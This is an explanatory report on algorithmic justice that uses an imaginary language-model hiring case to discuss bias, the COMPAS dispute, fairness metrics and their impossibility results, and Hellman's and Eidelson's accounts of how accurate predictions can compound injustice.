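# Algorithmic Justice: What Justice Requires of AI Systems Beyond Accuracy and Statistical Fairness

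## What algorithmic justice means

Algorithmic justice, a subject in ethics and political philosophy, concerns what people can rightfully claim from those who build and use AI systems that make decisions about them, give them information or make statements about them. Much of the research has dealt with the narrower questions of how accurate a system is and whether its errors fall evenly across groups such as men and women. A system can do well on both and still wrong someone, for example if she gets no reason for a refusal and has no way to contest it.

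Many of the systems at issue are now language models. These are AI systems trained on large amounts of text, and they answer questions, write and increasingly act on instructions. The developer builds the model, and the deployer, often a different organisation with different aims, puts it to use.

This report uses one imaginary case throughout. An employer has 1,000 applications and time for 50 interviews. It gives the applications and a job description to a general-purpose language model, which returns 50 names. The model's developer did not build it specifically to screen applicants, and the public also uses it as a chatbot to ask about medicines, tenancy law, religion, and whether a job like this one is worth applying for. The other 950 applicants receive a short rejection. Some of them would have done the job well, and one may have asked the same model for help with her CV.

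### From computer bias to algorithmic justice

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the philosophical groundwork for algorithmic justice to Langdon Winner, who stressed in the 1970s that the developers of a technology gain the most from it while people already at a disadvantage are harmed the most. In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum proposed a definition of bias that is still useful. They called a computer system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some individuals or groups in favour of others. The discrimination must be both systematic and unfair. A screening program that garbles one file in a hundred at random treats those applicants badly, but it isn't biased because its errors aren't systematic. A program that always ranks licensed drivers above unlicensed applicants for a driving job isn't biased either, because the ranking is systematic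 but not unfair.

Friedman and Nissenbaum sorted biases by where they come from. Pre-existing bias comes from social institutions and attitudes that were there before the system. In the hiring case, the model may have picked up from its training text that engineers are usually men. Technical bias comes from the limits and choices of the design. The model may be unable to take in 1,000 files at once, for example, and so read them in batches and favour whichever file comes first in each. Emergent bias appears only when a system is in use, with people or for purposes its designers did not plan for, as can happen when an employer uses a chatbot as a recruiter.

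The subject reached a wide public in 2016. That year the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, made different kinds of mistakes about black and white people, and the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini launched the Algorithmic Justice League. It is unclear who first used the phrase "algorithmic justice". According to the League, Buolamwini was a graduate student at MIT when face-analysis software struggled to detect her face but not those of her lighter-skinned colleagues. The software immediately detected a face she drew on her palm, and she had to wear a white mask to finish her project. Her later research found large gaps by gender and skin type in the performance of commercial products, including IBM's and Microsoft's.

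A better detector would have solved the problem with the mask, but most of what the Algorithmic Justice League now demands goes beyond better detection: a real choice about whether to deal with AI systems, a meaningful understanding of how they work, redress for harm, and accountability beyond companies regulating themselves. On the project's MIT page, *Algorithmic Justice League*, Buolamwini wrote of a "coded gaze" that helps determine who gets a job or a loan and how long someone stays in prison. The League also urges air travellers to consider opting out of face scans, advice that would make just as much sense if the scanners recognised every face perfectly.

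### Accuracy, fairness and justice

Accuracy is how well a system's output matches the facts. When a phone checks whether the person holding it is its owner, the answer is right or wrong at that moment. Predictions are harder to check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of a score meaning that seven in ten people like the person being scored will reoffend. The score can be accurate even if that person never does. Hiring is harder still to check because an employer sees how its recruits perform but not how the people it turned away would have performed, so it cannot simply count its mistakes.

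In computer science, fairness usually concerns how a system treats one person or group compared with another. This idea rests on the like cases maxim, which goes back to Aristotle and requires a decider to treat people alike when they are alike in the morally relevant respects. The maxim has little content until someone specifies which respects are relevant, and people disagree about that.

Justice covers more than accuracy and statistical fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* takes its core definition from the *Institutes* of the Roman emperor Justinian, "the constant and perpetual will to render to each his due". On this definition, people can demand justice, unlike charity, so anyone who denies a person her due wrongs her and does not merely disappoint her. Justice also requires an agent whose will affects how things go for others. The employer therefore owed the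 950 applicants something, and perhaps the developer did too, but it would be odd to say that the language model did.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that "algorithmic fairness" refers to debates about when the use of algorithms is fair, in whatever sense of "fair" applies to people and institutions generally. I think it is right not to treat algorithmic fairness as a new kind of fairness. Software does differ from a human official in ways that matter, since it can apply one rule to millions of people and its workings may be opaque to all of them. But these are differences in the facts to which a notion of fairness applies, and they don't show that we need a second notion. So nobody can settle whether a system is fair by choosing a formula and calling it "fairness". The encyclopedia also says that the technical literature "has a hole at its very center", because its contributors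 seldom say what they take fairness to require. Kong (2025), in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, argues that most of this research implicitly appeals to distributive equality, the idea that goods such as opportunities should go to people equally.

Neuman (2026) points out in *Justice After Identity* that every charge of bias assumes a standard from which the system departs, and that there are several possible standards. The figures alone don't determine which one is right. Suppose 400 of 1,000 applicants are women, and 15 of the 50 people shortlisted are women. Compared with the applicant pool, the shortlist is five women short. If the job requires a licence, and women make up 30% of the applicants who hold one, the shortlist matches the qualified pool exactly. But if the colleges that teach for the licence turned women away for years, that match may itself be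 grounds for complaint.

Nor does philosophy offer a single agreed standard. Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka (2026), in *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human-computer interaction*, distinguish six conceptions of a just distribution:

- capitalism, on which a distribution is just if it comes out of free exchange;
- socialism, on which goods should go to those who need them;
- fundamental rights, on which just institutions secure equal basic liberties for everyone;
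- utilitarianism, which favours whatever produces the most well-being in total;
- communitarianism, which leaves the standard to a community's own values;
- social justice in a narrow sense, on which groups, and marginalised groups above all, can voice their own needs and have them met.

An employer who follows the first will want to hire the applicants who bring in the most money, while one who follows the second has a reason to consider who has been out of work longest. The map is a little forced in places (it puts fundamental rights under "achievement" by counting being human as an achievement), and its makers limit it to Western thought. It still shows that two people who both want a just hiring system can want quite different systems.

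Fairness and justice can even conflict. The handbook chapter *Fairness* gives the example of calibration, which requires that a given risk score correspond to the same actual frequency of the outcome in every group. Calibration is an attractive interpretation of the maxim that like cases should be treated alike, but a calibrated system may achieve its accuracy by exploiting social patterns that result from unjust disadvantage, and so help to perpetuate them. The chapter argues that other values of justice should then take priority, because fairness has no value without just background institutions. *The Injustice of Fairness* (Davis and Williams, 2026) goes further and proposes replacing fairness altogether with repair and redress. Both positions seem to me too strong if they mean that fairness doesn't matter in an unjust society. An applicant whom the model marks down for her surname has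 a complaint whether or not the surrounding institutions are just.

### Comparative and non-comparative claims

In 1974 the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished between comparative and non-comparative claims of justice. A claim is comparative when we can work out what a person is due only by looking at others, and non-comparative when facts about that person are enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the distinction with a pie. To know how large a slice is rightfully John's, we have to know how many other people have a claim to the pie and what principle to use for sharing it. But if someone has already promised John the whole pie, we need to know only that.

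The two sorts of claim can conflict. Suppose several candidates deserve an academic honour about equally, but there are not enough honours for all of them. Honouring only some is unjust to the rest by comparison. Giving no honours would remove that inequality, but every candidate would then get less than they deserve. An employer with 50 interview slots and 80 equally good applicants is in a similar position, although it is less obvious that anyone deserves an interview the way a scholar may deserve an honour.

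Research on fair algorithms has mostly addressed comparative claims. In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) found that virtually all of its ideals are comparative. They show the problem with the example of a judge who denies parole to every defendant regardless of the facts of the case. No group fares worse than another, but the judge ignores each defendant's right to due process and leaves some in prison for far longer than they deserve. A metric that looks for gaps between groups will not detect these wrongs. Fazelpour and Lipton add that the metrics also miss some comparative wrongs. An employee whose appraisal suffers because of her height, in a job where height is irrelevant, can rightly compare herself with taller colleagues, but the metrics don't usually check for height.

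The parole example is persuasive partly because the law already defines what a judge owes a defendant. What an employer owes an applicant is less clear. If the model picked 50 names at random, everyone would have the same one-in-twenty chance, and selection rates would differ between groups only by luck. A strong applicant would still have grounds for complaint if the employer had promised in the advertisement to assess each application on its merits. Her claim would then be like John's to the pie. If the employer had promised nothing, someone would have to argue for that standard, since few people believe in a general right to a job interview. Non-comparative claims are no weaker than comparative ones, but they need a baseline that establishes what a person is owed.

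The same gap appears in markets. Michelson (2023), in *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning*, considers sellers' pricing programs that might learn to keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement between the sellers. Every customer then pays too much, so there may be no disparity to measure. Michelson uses "harm" and "injustice" as synonyms, but a high price that harms buyers is unjust only if they are entitled to something like a competitive price. His main point still holds, because metrics built to compare groups cannot show whether a price charged to everyone is unjust.

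*Non-Comparative Fairness for Human-Auditing and Its Relation to Traditional Fairness Notions* (2021) tries to capture non-comparative claims in a metric. It supposes an expert auditor whose judgements, *f*, are fair to each person considered individually, and it assesses a classifier, *g*, by whether its outputs agree with *f* to within a tolerance ε. No person's result affects the assessment of anyone else's. But the metric only measures distance from the auditor's judgements and assumes that those judgements are fair, so the auditor must still work out what fairness requires.

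Some evidence suggests that people who run such systems think in both ways. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026) reports on workshops with employees of Kiva, a nonprofit microlender that uses personalised recommendations. The employees raised concerns that went beyond comparative, distributional fairness. The workshops covered only one organisation and included its staff but not borrowers, but the finding suggests that the wider notion of justice is not confined to philosophy.

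Some writers reserve "fairness" for comparative claims and "justice" for noncomparative ones. American constitutional law draws a roughly similar distinction between equal protection and due process. The labels matter little as long as both kinds of claim are considered.

### Systems that allocate and systems that inform

Some systems allocate benefits and burdens, or help someone else to do so. Loans, bail and jobs are the standard examples, and most of the literature is about them. Other systems, such as search engines and translation services, inform people. The typical wrong in allocation is to deny someone a good that she should have had, whereas an informing system can misrepresent her or spread a demeaning picture of a group she belongs to, which researchers call a representational harm. In a 2013 study cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Latanya Sweeney found that searches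 for black-sounding first names were 25% more likely to bring up a result about an arrest record than searches for white-sounding ones. These results did not directly deny anyone a benefit, but an employer who looked up an applicant might have drawn conclusions from them.

The line between giving information and allocating opportunities was never sharp. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker studied an advertisement for careers in science and technology that was meant to reach men and women equally, but more men saw it. They hypothesized that other advertisers had outbid it for women's attention, which those advertisers value more than men's. The advertisement only gave information, but the information was about an opportunity, so showing it to more men than women was a kind of allocation.

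A general-purpose language model can both allocate opportunities and inform people, depending on its instructions. When an employer tells it to choose 50 names from 1,000 applications, it allocates. When a school-leaver asks it what sort of people become engineers, it informs, but a discouraging answer may deter her from ever applying, and an audit of the shortlist would not detect this. The developer's training shapes both responses, while the employer controls only the first use and may not know about the second. Testing the model as a recruiter therefore provides little evidence about how it answers the public, and the same is true in reverse.

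### Procedure, substance and structure

Procedural justice is justice in how a decision is made. In the hiring case, it depends partly on whether the model applies the same criteria to every file and whether a rejected applicant can get a person to review their file.

Substantive justice is justice in the resulting distribution of benefits and burdens. It concerns the 50 names themselves and, later, who gets work.

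Structural injustice occurs when institutions and practices together put some groups at a lasting disadvantage, even if no one intends it. If most employers favour an unbroken work history and women do most unpaid care, women will repeatedly lose out, even though each employer is only following an ordinary rule.

Structural injustice is the most disputed of these ideas, and the dispute goes back to the point about agents. Iris Marion Young, its leading proponent, held that such injustice can arise while people and institutions pursue their own goals, mostly within accepted rules. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, some critics reply that calling something an injustice expresses a grievance, which makes sense only against a culpable agent. Others would hold individuals liable for outcomes they neither intended nor foresaw. If the first critics are right, a woman among the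 950 rejected applicants who has a gap in her work history has no grievance until she can find someone at fault, and the employer, the developer and the people whose text trained the model can each point to the others. Under the second view, the employer may have to put things right even if it did nothing blameworthy.

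## What fairness metrics measure and leave open

Computing a fairness metric requires only a record of what a system predicted for each person, which group the person belongs to and, for most metrics, what happened afterwards. An outsider with that record can check a system without establishing who is at fault, even if the owner keeps the system's workings secret. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) lists eleven such metrics, but most of the argument concerns demographic parity, calibration and equalized odds.

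### Three metrics and their formulas

In the hiring case, let A be an applicant's group, S the score the model gives her, and D the decision, with D = 1 if she makes the shortlist. Let Y = 1 if she would do the job well (an "actual positive") and Y = 0 if she would not (an "actual negative"). Then P(D = 1 | A = a) is the share of group a that makes the shortlist.

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires the same selection rate in every group:

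P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b)

A shortlist with 15 of 400 women and 35 of 600 men fails this test, since it contains 3.75% of the women and 5.8% of the men. Practitioners often use a looser version, the four-fifths rule, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. The shortlist fails this version too, because the women's rate is 64% of the men's. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* points out that the four-fifths rule is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination, and that it flags some harmless practices and misses some that deserve scrutiny.

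As a formula, calibration (same score, same actual frequency of the outcome) is:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = b)

Hedden's version also requires this frequency to equal the score, so 80% of people with a score of 0.8 must be positive. For a yes-or-no prediction, the counterpart is that groups have equal positive predictive value (PPV), the share of predicted positives who are actually positive.

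Equalized odds requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates:

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

P(D = 0 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(D = 0 | Y = 1, A = b)

The false positive rate (FPR) is the number of false positives divided by the number of actual negatives. The false negative rate (FNR) is the number of false negatives divided by the number of actual positives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mistakenly defines the FPR as false positives divided by everyone *predicted* to be positive, which is 1 − PPV. Under that definition, equal false positive rates and equal predictive values would be the same requirement, and much of the dispute described below could not have arisen.

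The metrics need different data. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) notes that demographic parity requires no knowledge of the true outcomes, and that many legal and professional frameworks have adopted it for that reason. Equalized odds requires reliable outcome data for everyone. The employer has none for the 950 rejected applicants, so it cannot calculate its false negative rate. But if base rates differ, meaning that a larger share of one group has the trait, even an algorithm that predicted everyone perfectly would violate demographic parity.

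### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016 ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10 and does not use race as an input. ProPublica counted scores of 5 and above as "high risk" and compared them with later arrests. *Fairness in machine learning* (Long 2020) gives the figures. Among black defendants with no new arrest, 805 of 1,795 had received a high score, a false positive rate of 44.9%. Among white defendants with no new arrest, 349 of 1,488 had, a rate of 23.5%. The opposite error was more common for white defendants. Among defendants with a new arrest, 47.7% of white defendants had received a low score, compared with 28.0% of black defendants.

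Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied in July that ProPublica had used the wrong measure. Black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend, so the scores were calibrated. Both sides had their main facts right. Hellman (2020) explains in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that Northpointe compared the later conduct of defendants who had received the same score, whereas ProPublica compared the scores of defendants whose later conduct was the same. The maxim that like cases should be treated alike doesn't decide between these measures, because two defendants can be alike in their score or in their conduct.

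That autumn Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), proved that no one could have satisfied both sides except in special cases. Alexandra Chouldechova proved a similar result for yes-or-no predictions. Long cites a 1976 paper in which Hunter and Schmidt had already observed that the two requirements almost always conflict.

### Why the metrics conflict

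The conflict follows from an identity that holds for any group and any yes-or-no predictor. Take a group of N people with base rate p. It contains pN actual positives, and the predictor catches a share 1 − FNR of them, which makes (1 − FNR) × pN true positives. For each true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives, by the definition of PPV. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N actual negatives gives

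FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, only p/(1 − p) differs on the right side of the equation. Their false positive rates must therefore differ, unless the predictor makes no false positives or misses every positive case.

Two imaginary groups of 1,000 defendants show the size of the effect. In both groups, 80% of high scorers and 20% of low scorers are arrested again, so the scores are calibrated.

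| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 32% |
| High scorers | 500 (400 positive, 100 negative) | 200 (160 positive, 40 negative) |
| Low scorers | 500 (100 positive, 400 negative) | 800 (160 positive, 640 negative) |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/680 = 5.9% |
| False negative rate | 100/500 = 20% | 160/320 = 50% |

A harmless member of group A is more than three times as likely to have a high score as a harmless member of group B, although a high score is equally reliable in both groups. COMPAS shows the same pattern. The rearrest rate in the data was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Applying the identity to those base rates and ProPublica's error rates gives a PPV of about 63% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants. The "high risk" label was therefore slightly more reliable for black defendants, even though their false positive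 rate was almost twice as high.

For continuous scores, Kleinberg and his co-authors allow two exceptions, equal base rates and perfect prediction. Requiring only approximate fairness doesn't help much, because the data must still come close to one of these exceptions. Other metrics conflict too. *Maximal combinations of fairness definitions* examines seven common metrics and finds that at most three can hold at once.

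The impossibility theorem shows only that a prediction system cannot satisfy all the fairness metrics at once. This creates a moral dilemma only if fairness requires every one of them. Some scholars concluded from the theorem that fair prediction is impossible. Ben Green and Lily Hu objected that this mistakes a conflict between statistics for proof that fairness is impossible. Green's later proposal for getting around the theorem concerns fair outcomes.

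### People, coins and rooms

Hedden argues that fairness doesn't require most of them. Each person in an imaginary population receives a coin at random, and then a place in room A or room B, also at random. Every coin carries a label with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm has to predict whose coin will land heads. It reads the label, gives that number as the person's risk score, and predicts heads if the number is above 0.5. The argument then runs:

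1. If a perfectly fair algorithm can violate a criterion, that criterion is not necessary for fairness.
2. The coin-reading algorithm is perfectly fair.
3. The coin-reading algorithm can violate every one of the eleven criteria except calibration.
4. So no criterion except calibration can be necessary for fairness.

Premise 1 only states what "necessary" means. Hedden supports premise 2 by pointing out that the algorithm doesn't use the rooms, that the label is plainly the relevant information and isn't a proxy for the room, and that no other method could be expected to predict better.

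Premise 3 follows from arithmetic. Room A has twelve people with coins labelled 0.75 and eight with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has ten people with coins labelled 0.6 and ten with coins labelled 0.4. Suppose the coins land exactly as often as their labels imply. Ten of the twenty people in each room then get heads, so the base rates are equal. But the algorithm predicts heads for twelve people in room A and ten in room B, which violates demographic parity. The false positive rate is 3/10 in room A and 4/10 in room B, the false negative rate is 1/10 against 4/10, and the PPV is 3/4 against 3/5. Unequal base rates are therefore not the only reason these metrics can differ between groups.

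Calibration holds in the coin example because each score is the chance of heads. That doesn't prove that fairness requires calibration, but Hedden gives a separate reason to think it might. If a score were miscalibrated, the same number would be evidence of different things depending on a person's group, which looks like treating people differently because of their group. Hedden does not think calibration is sufficient for fairness.

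One objection is that rooms differ from races, since nobody has oppressed the people in room B and being in room B doesn't affect which coin a person holds. Hedden accepts this and replies that one counterexample is enough. It does refute the claim that equal error rates are necessary everywhere, but ProPublica's readers can hold the narrower view that equal error rates matter where a group has a history of mistreatment that shapes the evidence about its members. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone's idea of predictive justice is a view of this kind. *People are not coins* (2022) also disputes the inference from coins to people, arguing that morally different kinds of prediction call for different fairness constraints.

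The case for calibration can also be challenged. Hedden considers a variant in which the coins have no labels, but everyone in room A is known to have a 0.1 chance of heads and everyone in room B a 0.3 chance. Calibrated scores then have to use room membership, which Hedden would sooner accept than give up calibration. An employer with little data on its applicants could likewise have to score them by sex for its scores to be calibrated, which many people would consider clearly unfair.

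*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* points out that in ordinary hiring, people do not usually infer unfair bias from a lack of calibration. An interviewer's "eight out of ten" may well predict performance differently for graduates of her own university than for other candidates, but few would call her unfair for that alone. Loi (2022) argues in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* that a breach of calibration is unfair in some contexts but not in others, so no single example can settle whether fairness requires calibration.

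### Inframarginality

The two rooms have different error rates because the people in room A are easier to predict. Their coins are far from the 0.5 threshold, while the coins in room B are close to it. People close to a threshold are called marginal, and people far from it are called inframarginal. Ian Ayres described the resulting problem in 2002, and Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel later applied it to algorithms. On their view, fairness depends on how marginal cases are treated, so the least promising woman on the shortlist should be exactly as promising as the least promising man. But an error rate averages over everyone, including people whose cases were never in doubt.

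This can mislead an auditor. Suppose the employer shortlists anyone with at least a 60% chance of doing the job well. If most of the women above that line have a 90% chance and most of the men have a 65% chance, the women it hires will do better on average. The employer will seem to have set a higher bar for women, even though the bar was the same. An employer that does set different bars, requiring 80% from women and 60% from men, can still end up with equal success rates if enough of the men are very strong. Looking only at applicants who barely cleared the bar would avoid both mistakes, but an auditor can identify them only after deciding which features of an applicant ought to count, and people often disagree about that.

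### Error rates as evidence, and the costs of error

Hellman disagrees with Hedden about calibration because a calibrated score bears on what a judge should believe about a defendant, whereas fairness mostly concerns how the judge should treat him. Treatment depends on how a decision-maker weighs false positives against false negatives. Airport security accepts many needless searches to avoid missing one terrorist, while criminal courts would rather let ten guilty people go than convict one innocent person. It would be unfair to weigh errors the airport's way for black defendants and the court's way for white defendants. A difference between the groups in the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate might be a sign of this. For COMPAS, the ratio was about 1.6 for black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants.

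Hellman does not conclude that COMPAS was unfair, because the ratio also depends on base rates. In the table above, a court that treats every high scorer alike produces a ratio of 1 in group A and about 0.12 in group B. An unequal ratio is therefore evidence of unfairness but is not itself unfair. It is a reason to spend money on checking the data and to ask whether an earlier injustice produced the difference in base rates. Hedden can agree with that much, because he allows that a violated metric may be some evidence of bias.

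Long allows that false positive rates can matter indirectly but denies that they measure fairness itself, and starts from the costs of error. If a decider can put a value on each of the four possible results (true and false positives, true and false negatives), it should act whenever the probability exceeds

p* = (TN − FP) / (TN − FP + TP − FN)

where the letters stand for those values. If correct decisions count as 0, a needless detention as −4 and a mistaken release as −1, the threshold is 4/5, and a judge should detain only defendants with more than an 80% chance of a new arrest. Base rates don't appear in the formula. What can justify different thresholds for different groups is a difference in what errors cost them, and Long thinks there are many reasons to believe that detention harms black defendants and their communities more.

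Equalizing false positive rates moves the thresholds without regard to how much detention harms the people concerned. To raise group B's false positive rate to group A's 20%, a court would have to detain 120 of group B's low scorers, 96 of whom would not have been arrested again, while releasing low scorers in group A with the same risk. It could instead lower group A's rate by releasing about 350 of that group's high scorers, about 280 of whom would be arrested again.

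On Long's account, calibration matters because miscalibrated scores shift the threshold without anyone noticing. If a score of 8 means an 80% risk for white defendants but 60% for black defendants, and a judge detains everyone with an 8, the black defendants run twice the risk of needless detention. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) treats the gap, here 20 percentage points, as a measure of how unfair the score is. It also notes that a decision-maker who knows about the gap has an incentive to treat people differently by group.

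Long argues against false positive rates as a measure of fairness using the example of a student called Filbert. A teacher marks two sections of a course by the same standard, and 80% of the B grades in each section are correct. In one section, two of the twenty papers that deserve an A wrongly get a B, compared with four of ten in the other. Filbert, one of the four, complains that being in his section made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. His grade is wrong, but his section didn't cause the error, since the teacher would have marked the same paper the same way in the other section.

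### Evidence, matched groups and the choice of group

Group membership affects the evidence about many disadvantaged people, whereas Filbert's section doesn't affect the evidence about his work. David Gray Grant bases his defence of equalized odds on this effect. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his argument, disadvantaged people tend to have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes. For example, living in a poor neighbourhood predicts loan default, so a poor applicant who would repay has trouble showing it. Grant calls this evidentiary unfairness. A calibrated score does not remove this unfairness and may even depend on it.

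Grant's point also weakens the analogy with coins. Before the toss, each person in the two rooms has only a coin with a certain bias, and the algorithm reads every bias correctly, so its mistakes come from pure chance. A reliable borrower whom a bank refuses because her neighbours default has a different complaint, because there was already a fact about her that the bank's evidence didn't show. This seems the best reason for caring about error rates in themselves, but it doesn't show that equalizing them is the right remedy, since the bank could look for better evidence instead.

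Beigang (2023), in *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, tries to keep both kinds of metric by changing the groups under comparison. An auditor first matches people who are similar in every respect except the protected trait, then applies the metrics to the matched groups. Honenberger, Ola and colleagues, in *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility*, examine Beigang's claim that matching reduces the conflict between equalized odds and predictive value. Matching would reduce it because people who match in everything relevant should have similar base rates, and the impossibility result applies only when base rates differ. Hedden's example also no longer counts against the metrics, because no coin in room A matches any coin in room B, so there are no matched people to compare.

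Deciding which characteristics to match on is difficult. If a bank refuses a black applicant and accepts a white one with a higher income, the disparity disappears from an audit that matches applicants by income. Someone who thinks that lower income is part of being black in an unequal society will say that this audit has excluded the disparity it was meant to detect. Matching by income can show that the bank treats applicants with equal incomes equally, which leaves open whether income is the right basis for comparison.

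Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, disputes the claim that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" for everyone, on the grounds that each person belongs to many groups. In Hu's example, an algorithm gives Emily, a 20-year-old white woman, a score of 8. Among people with that score, the outcome occurs 80% of the time for both black and white people, and for both 20-year-olds and 35-year-olds, so the score is calibrated by race and by age. But the outcome occurs for 92.5% of the men with an 8, 67.5% of the women, and 70% of the white women aged 20. Emily's 8 could therefore mean 80%, 67.5% or 70%, and calibration by race gives no reason to choose 80%.

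Statisticians call this the reference class problem. Calibrating for more groups reduces the problem but does not solve it, because only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every group. Any other predictor is miscalibrated for the group made up of the people it gets wrong. If a court knew the right reference class for each defendant, it could look up the probability directly and would not need calibration as a safeguard.

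A defender of calibration can make the weaker claim that it protects women as a group, or black people as a group. Hu thinks this offers little comfort to an individual, who wants to know whether her own score is right. This is a fair objection to the slogan, but the weaker claim still has practical value. If a score generally overstates women's risk, a court that takes it at face value will detain more women than it means to, and checking calibration by sex will reveal the overstatement. Hu's argument applies equally to other group metrics when people use them to draw conclusions about individuals.

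### What the metrics leave open

Without fairness metrics, outsiders could not have shown how differently COMPAS's errors fell on black and white defendants. A calibration check can expose a score that overstates a whole group's risk, and investigators can use a gap in error rates to decide where to look. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, by Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, gives perhaps the most sensible account of what these metrics are for. No real system achieves a perfectly just distribution, but a group metric can show whether the departures from it fall more heavily on some groups than on others. For example, if every applicant who would do the job well ought to get an interview, a higher false negative rate for women means that the employer overlooks good women more often than good men.

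On this account, someone has to say what a just distribution would be before the metric has anything to measure. Several other moral questions also need an answer from outside the statistics:

- Is the system predicting the right thing? COMPAS's makers and ProPublica both relied on arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes.
- What does each kind of error cost, and who bears it? Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues that most definitions of bias take the decider's own goal, such as profit, as the standard, and would have researchers study how decisions change people's welfare.
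- Which groups should an auditor compare? Hu's example shows that the answer can reverse the verdict.
- Should anyone be making this decision on the basis of a prediction? Long assumes for the sake of argument that courts may detain people for what they might do, but suspects that even the "correct" detentions violate their rights.

A gap between groups also does not show what caused it. Fazelpour and Lipton stress that the same departure from an ideal can arise in different ways, and that closing it without knowing how it arose may do harm. If the employer's shortlist is five women short of parity, the model may have scored women too low, the advertisement may have attracted weaker female applicants, or colleges may have kept women from getting the licence. The gap is the same in each case, but different people are responsible, and adding five women to the shortlist would not change the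 advertisement or the colleges.

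## How an accurate prediction can be unjust

Suppose the shortlist is five women short because colleges kept women from getting the licence. The model makes no mistake when it picks fewer women, since fewer of them can do the job, and cleaner data would not change the result. *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (Hellman 2020) separates this problem from the more familiar one of biased data. If sexist managers underrate women and a program is trained on their appraisals, injustice has made the data false, and better measurement would help. But if badly funded schools leave pupils with fewer skills, their low test scores are accurate, and better measurement would not fix the problem.

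### Compounding injustice

Hellman gives the example of Darnell, who wants a loan to buy a house. Employers have repeatedly passed him over because he is black, so he earns less than he otherwise would. To add numbers to the example, suppose that his chance of default is 12%, that it would have been 6% if employers had treated him fairly, and that the lender scores him accurately and refuses anyone above 10%.

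1. Employers wronged Darnell, and his low income is an effect of that wrong.
2. The lender refuses him because of his low income, so it takes an effect of the wrong as its reason for acting.
3. The refusal makes the harm worse, because he now has a badly paid job and no house.
4. Anyone who does both of these things compounds the injustice, and that is a moral reason against doing them.
5. So the lender has a moral reason not to refuse Darnell, although other reasons may outweigh it.

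Premise 2 excludes people who merely happen to make a victim's life harder. If a shop is struggling after a robbery and a rival opens down the street for unrelated reasons, the rival adds to the harm but does not compound the injustice.

The argument depends most on premise 4, which Hellman supports mainly with cases. In the clearest one, Amy has been abused by her partner. Women in her position are more likely to die in the coming year, so an insurer that prices by risk will charge her more for life insurance. The insurer is right about the risk and had no part in the abuse, yet it seems wrong to add higher premiums to the harm she has already suffered. Amy's insurer uses the abuse itself as its reason, whereas Darnell's lender uses only one of the effects of discrimination. Hellman thinks using an effect is enough, because the lender chooses its criteria and knows the kind of society in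 which it applies them.

Hellman accepts the objection that the lender did not cause the injustice. Her claim concerns what the lender does now, which will either carry the harm into another part of Darnell's life or keep it from spreading. In some cases, lenders may also have contributed to the injustice, since predatory lending may be one cause of a bad credit history.

The conclusion is modest, because a reason strong enough to justify a small loss may not justify a larger one. Suppose the lender earns $1,000 on a loan that is repaid and loses $9,000 on a default. Lending to Darnell then costs it $200 on average. If his risk were 30%, the average loss would be $2,000. Hellman accepts that her principle may help only people who fall just below the cutoff.

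Dropping income and letting machine learning find other predictors may not solve the lender's problem, because credit history, health and marital status may be effects of the same discrimination. Low pay makes it harder to pay bills on time and, on average, to marry. A developer therefore has to look deliberately for predictors that injustice has affected less. If they predict repayment equally well, the lender can use them without losing accuracy. The lender will seldom know why a particular applicant is poor. Hellman argues that it should act on the best evidence it has, giving less weight to the reason not to compound injustice when an unjust cause is less likely.

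### Eidelson on patterned inequality

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, agrees that acting on an accurate score can be wrong, but doubts that a person's history explains why. In his version of the robbed shop example, a chain opens branches wherever it finds unmet demand, and the robbery has left demand unmet. The chain is acting on an effect of the wrong, as premise 2 requires. Yet staying away to let the shop recover would be charity rather than something the chain owed.

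Eidelson makes the same point about a prisoner who is denied early release because of his score on a personality test, and who would have scored better if he had not been abused as a child. The test would predict violence just as well in a world without child abuse, so the state isn't using the abuse against him. On Eidelson's view, Amy's case feels different for two other reasons. An insurer that enters abuse into its tables as one more variable seems to accept the abuse, and the insurer also puts a new burden on someone who is already badly off through no fault of her own.

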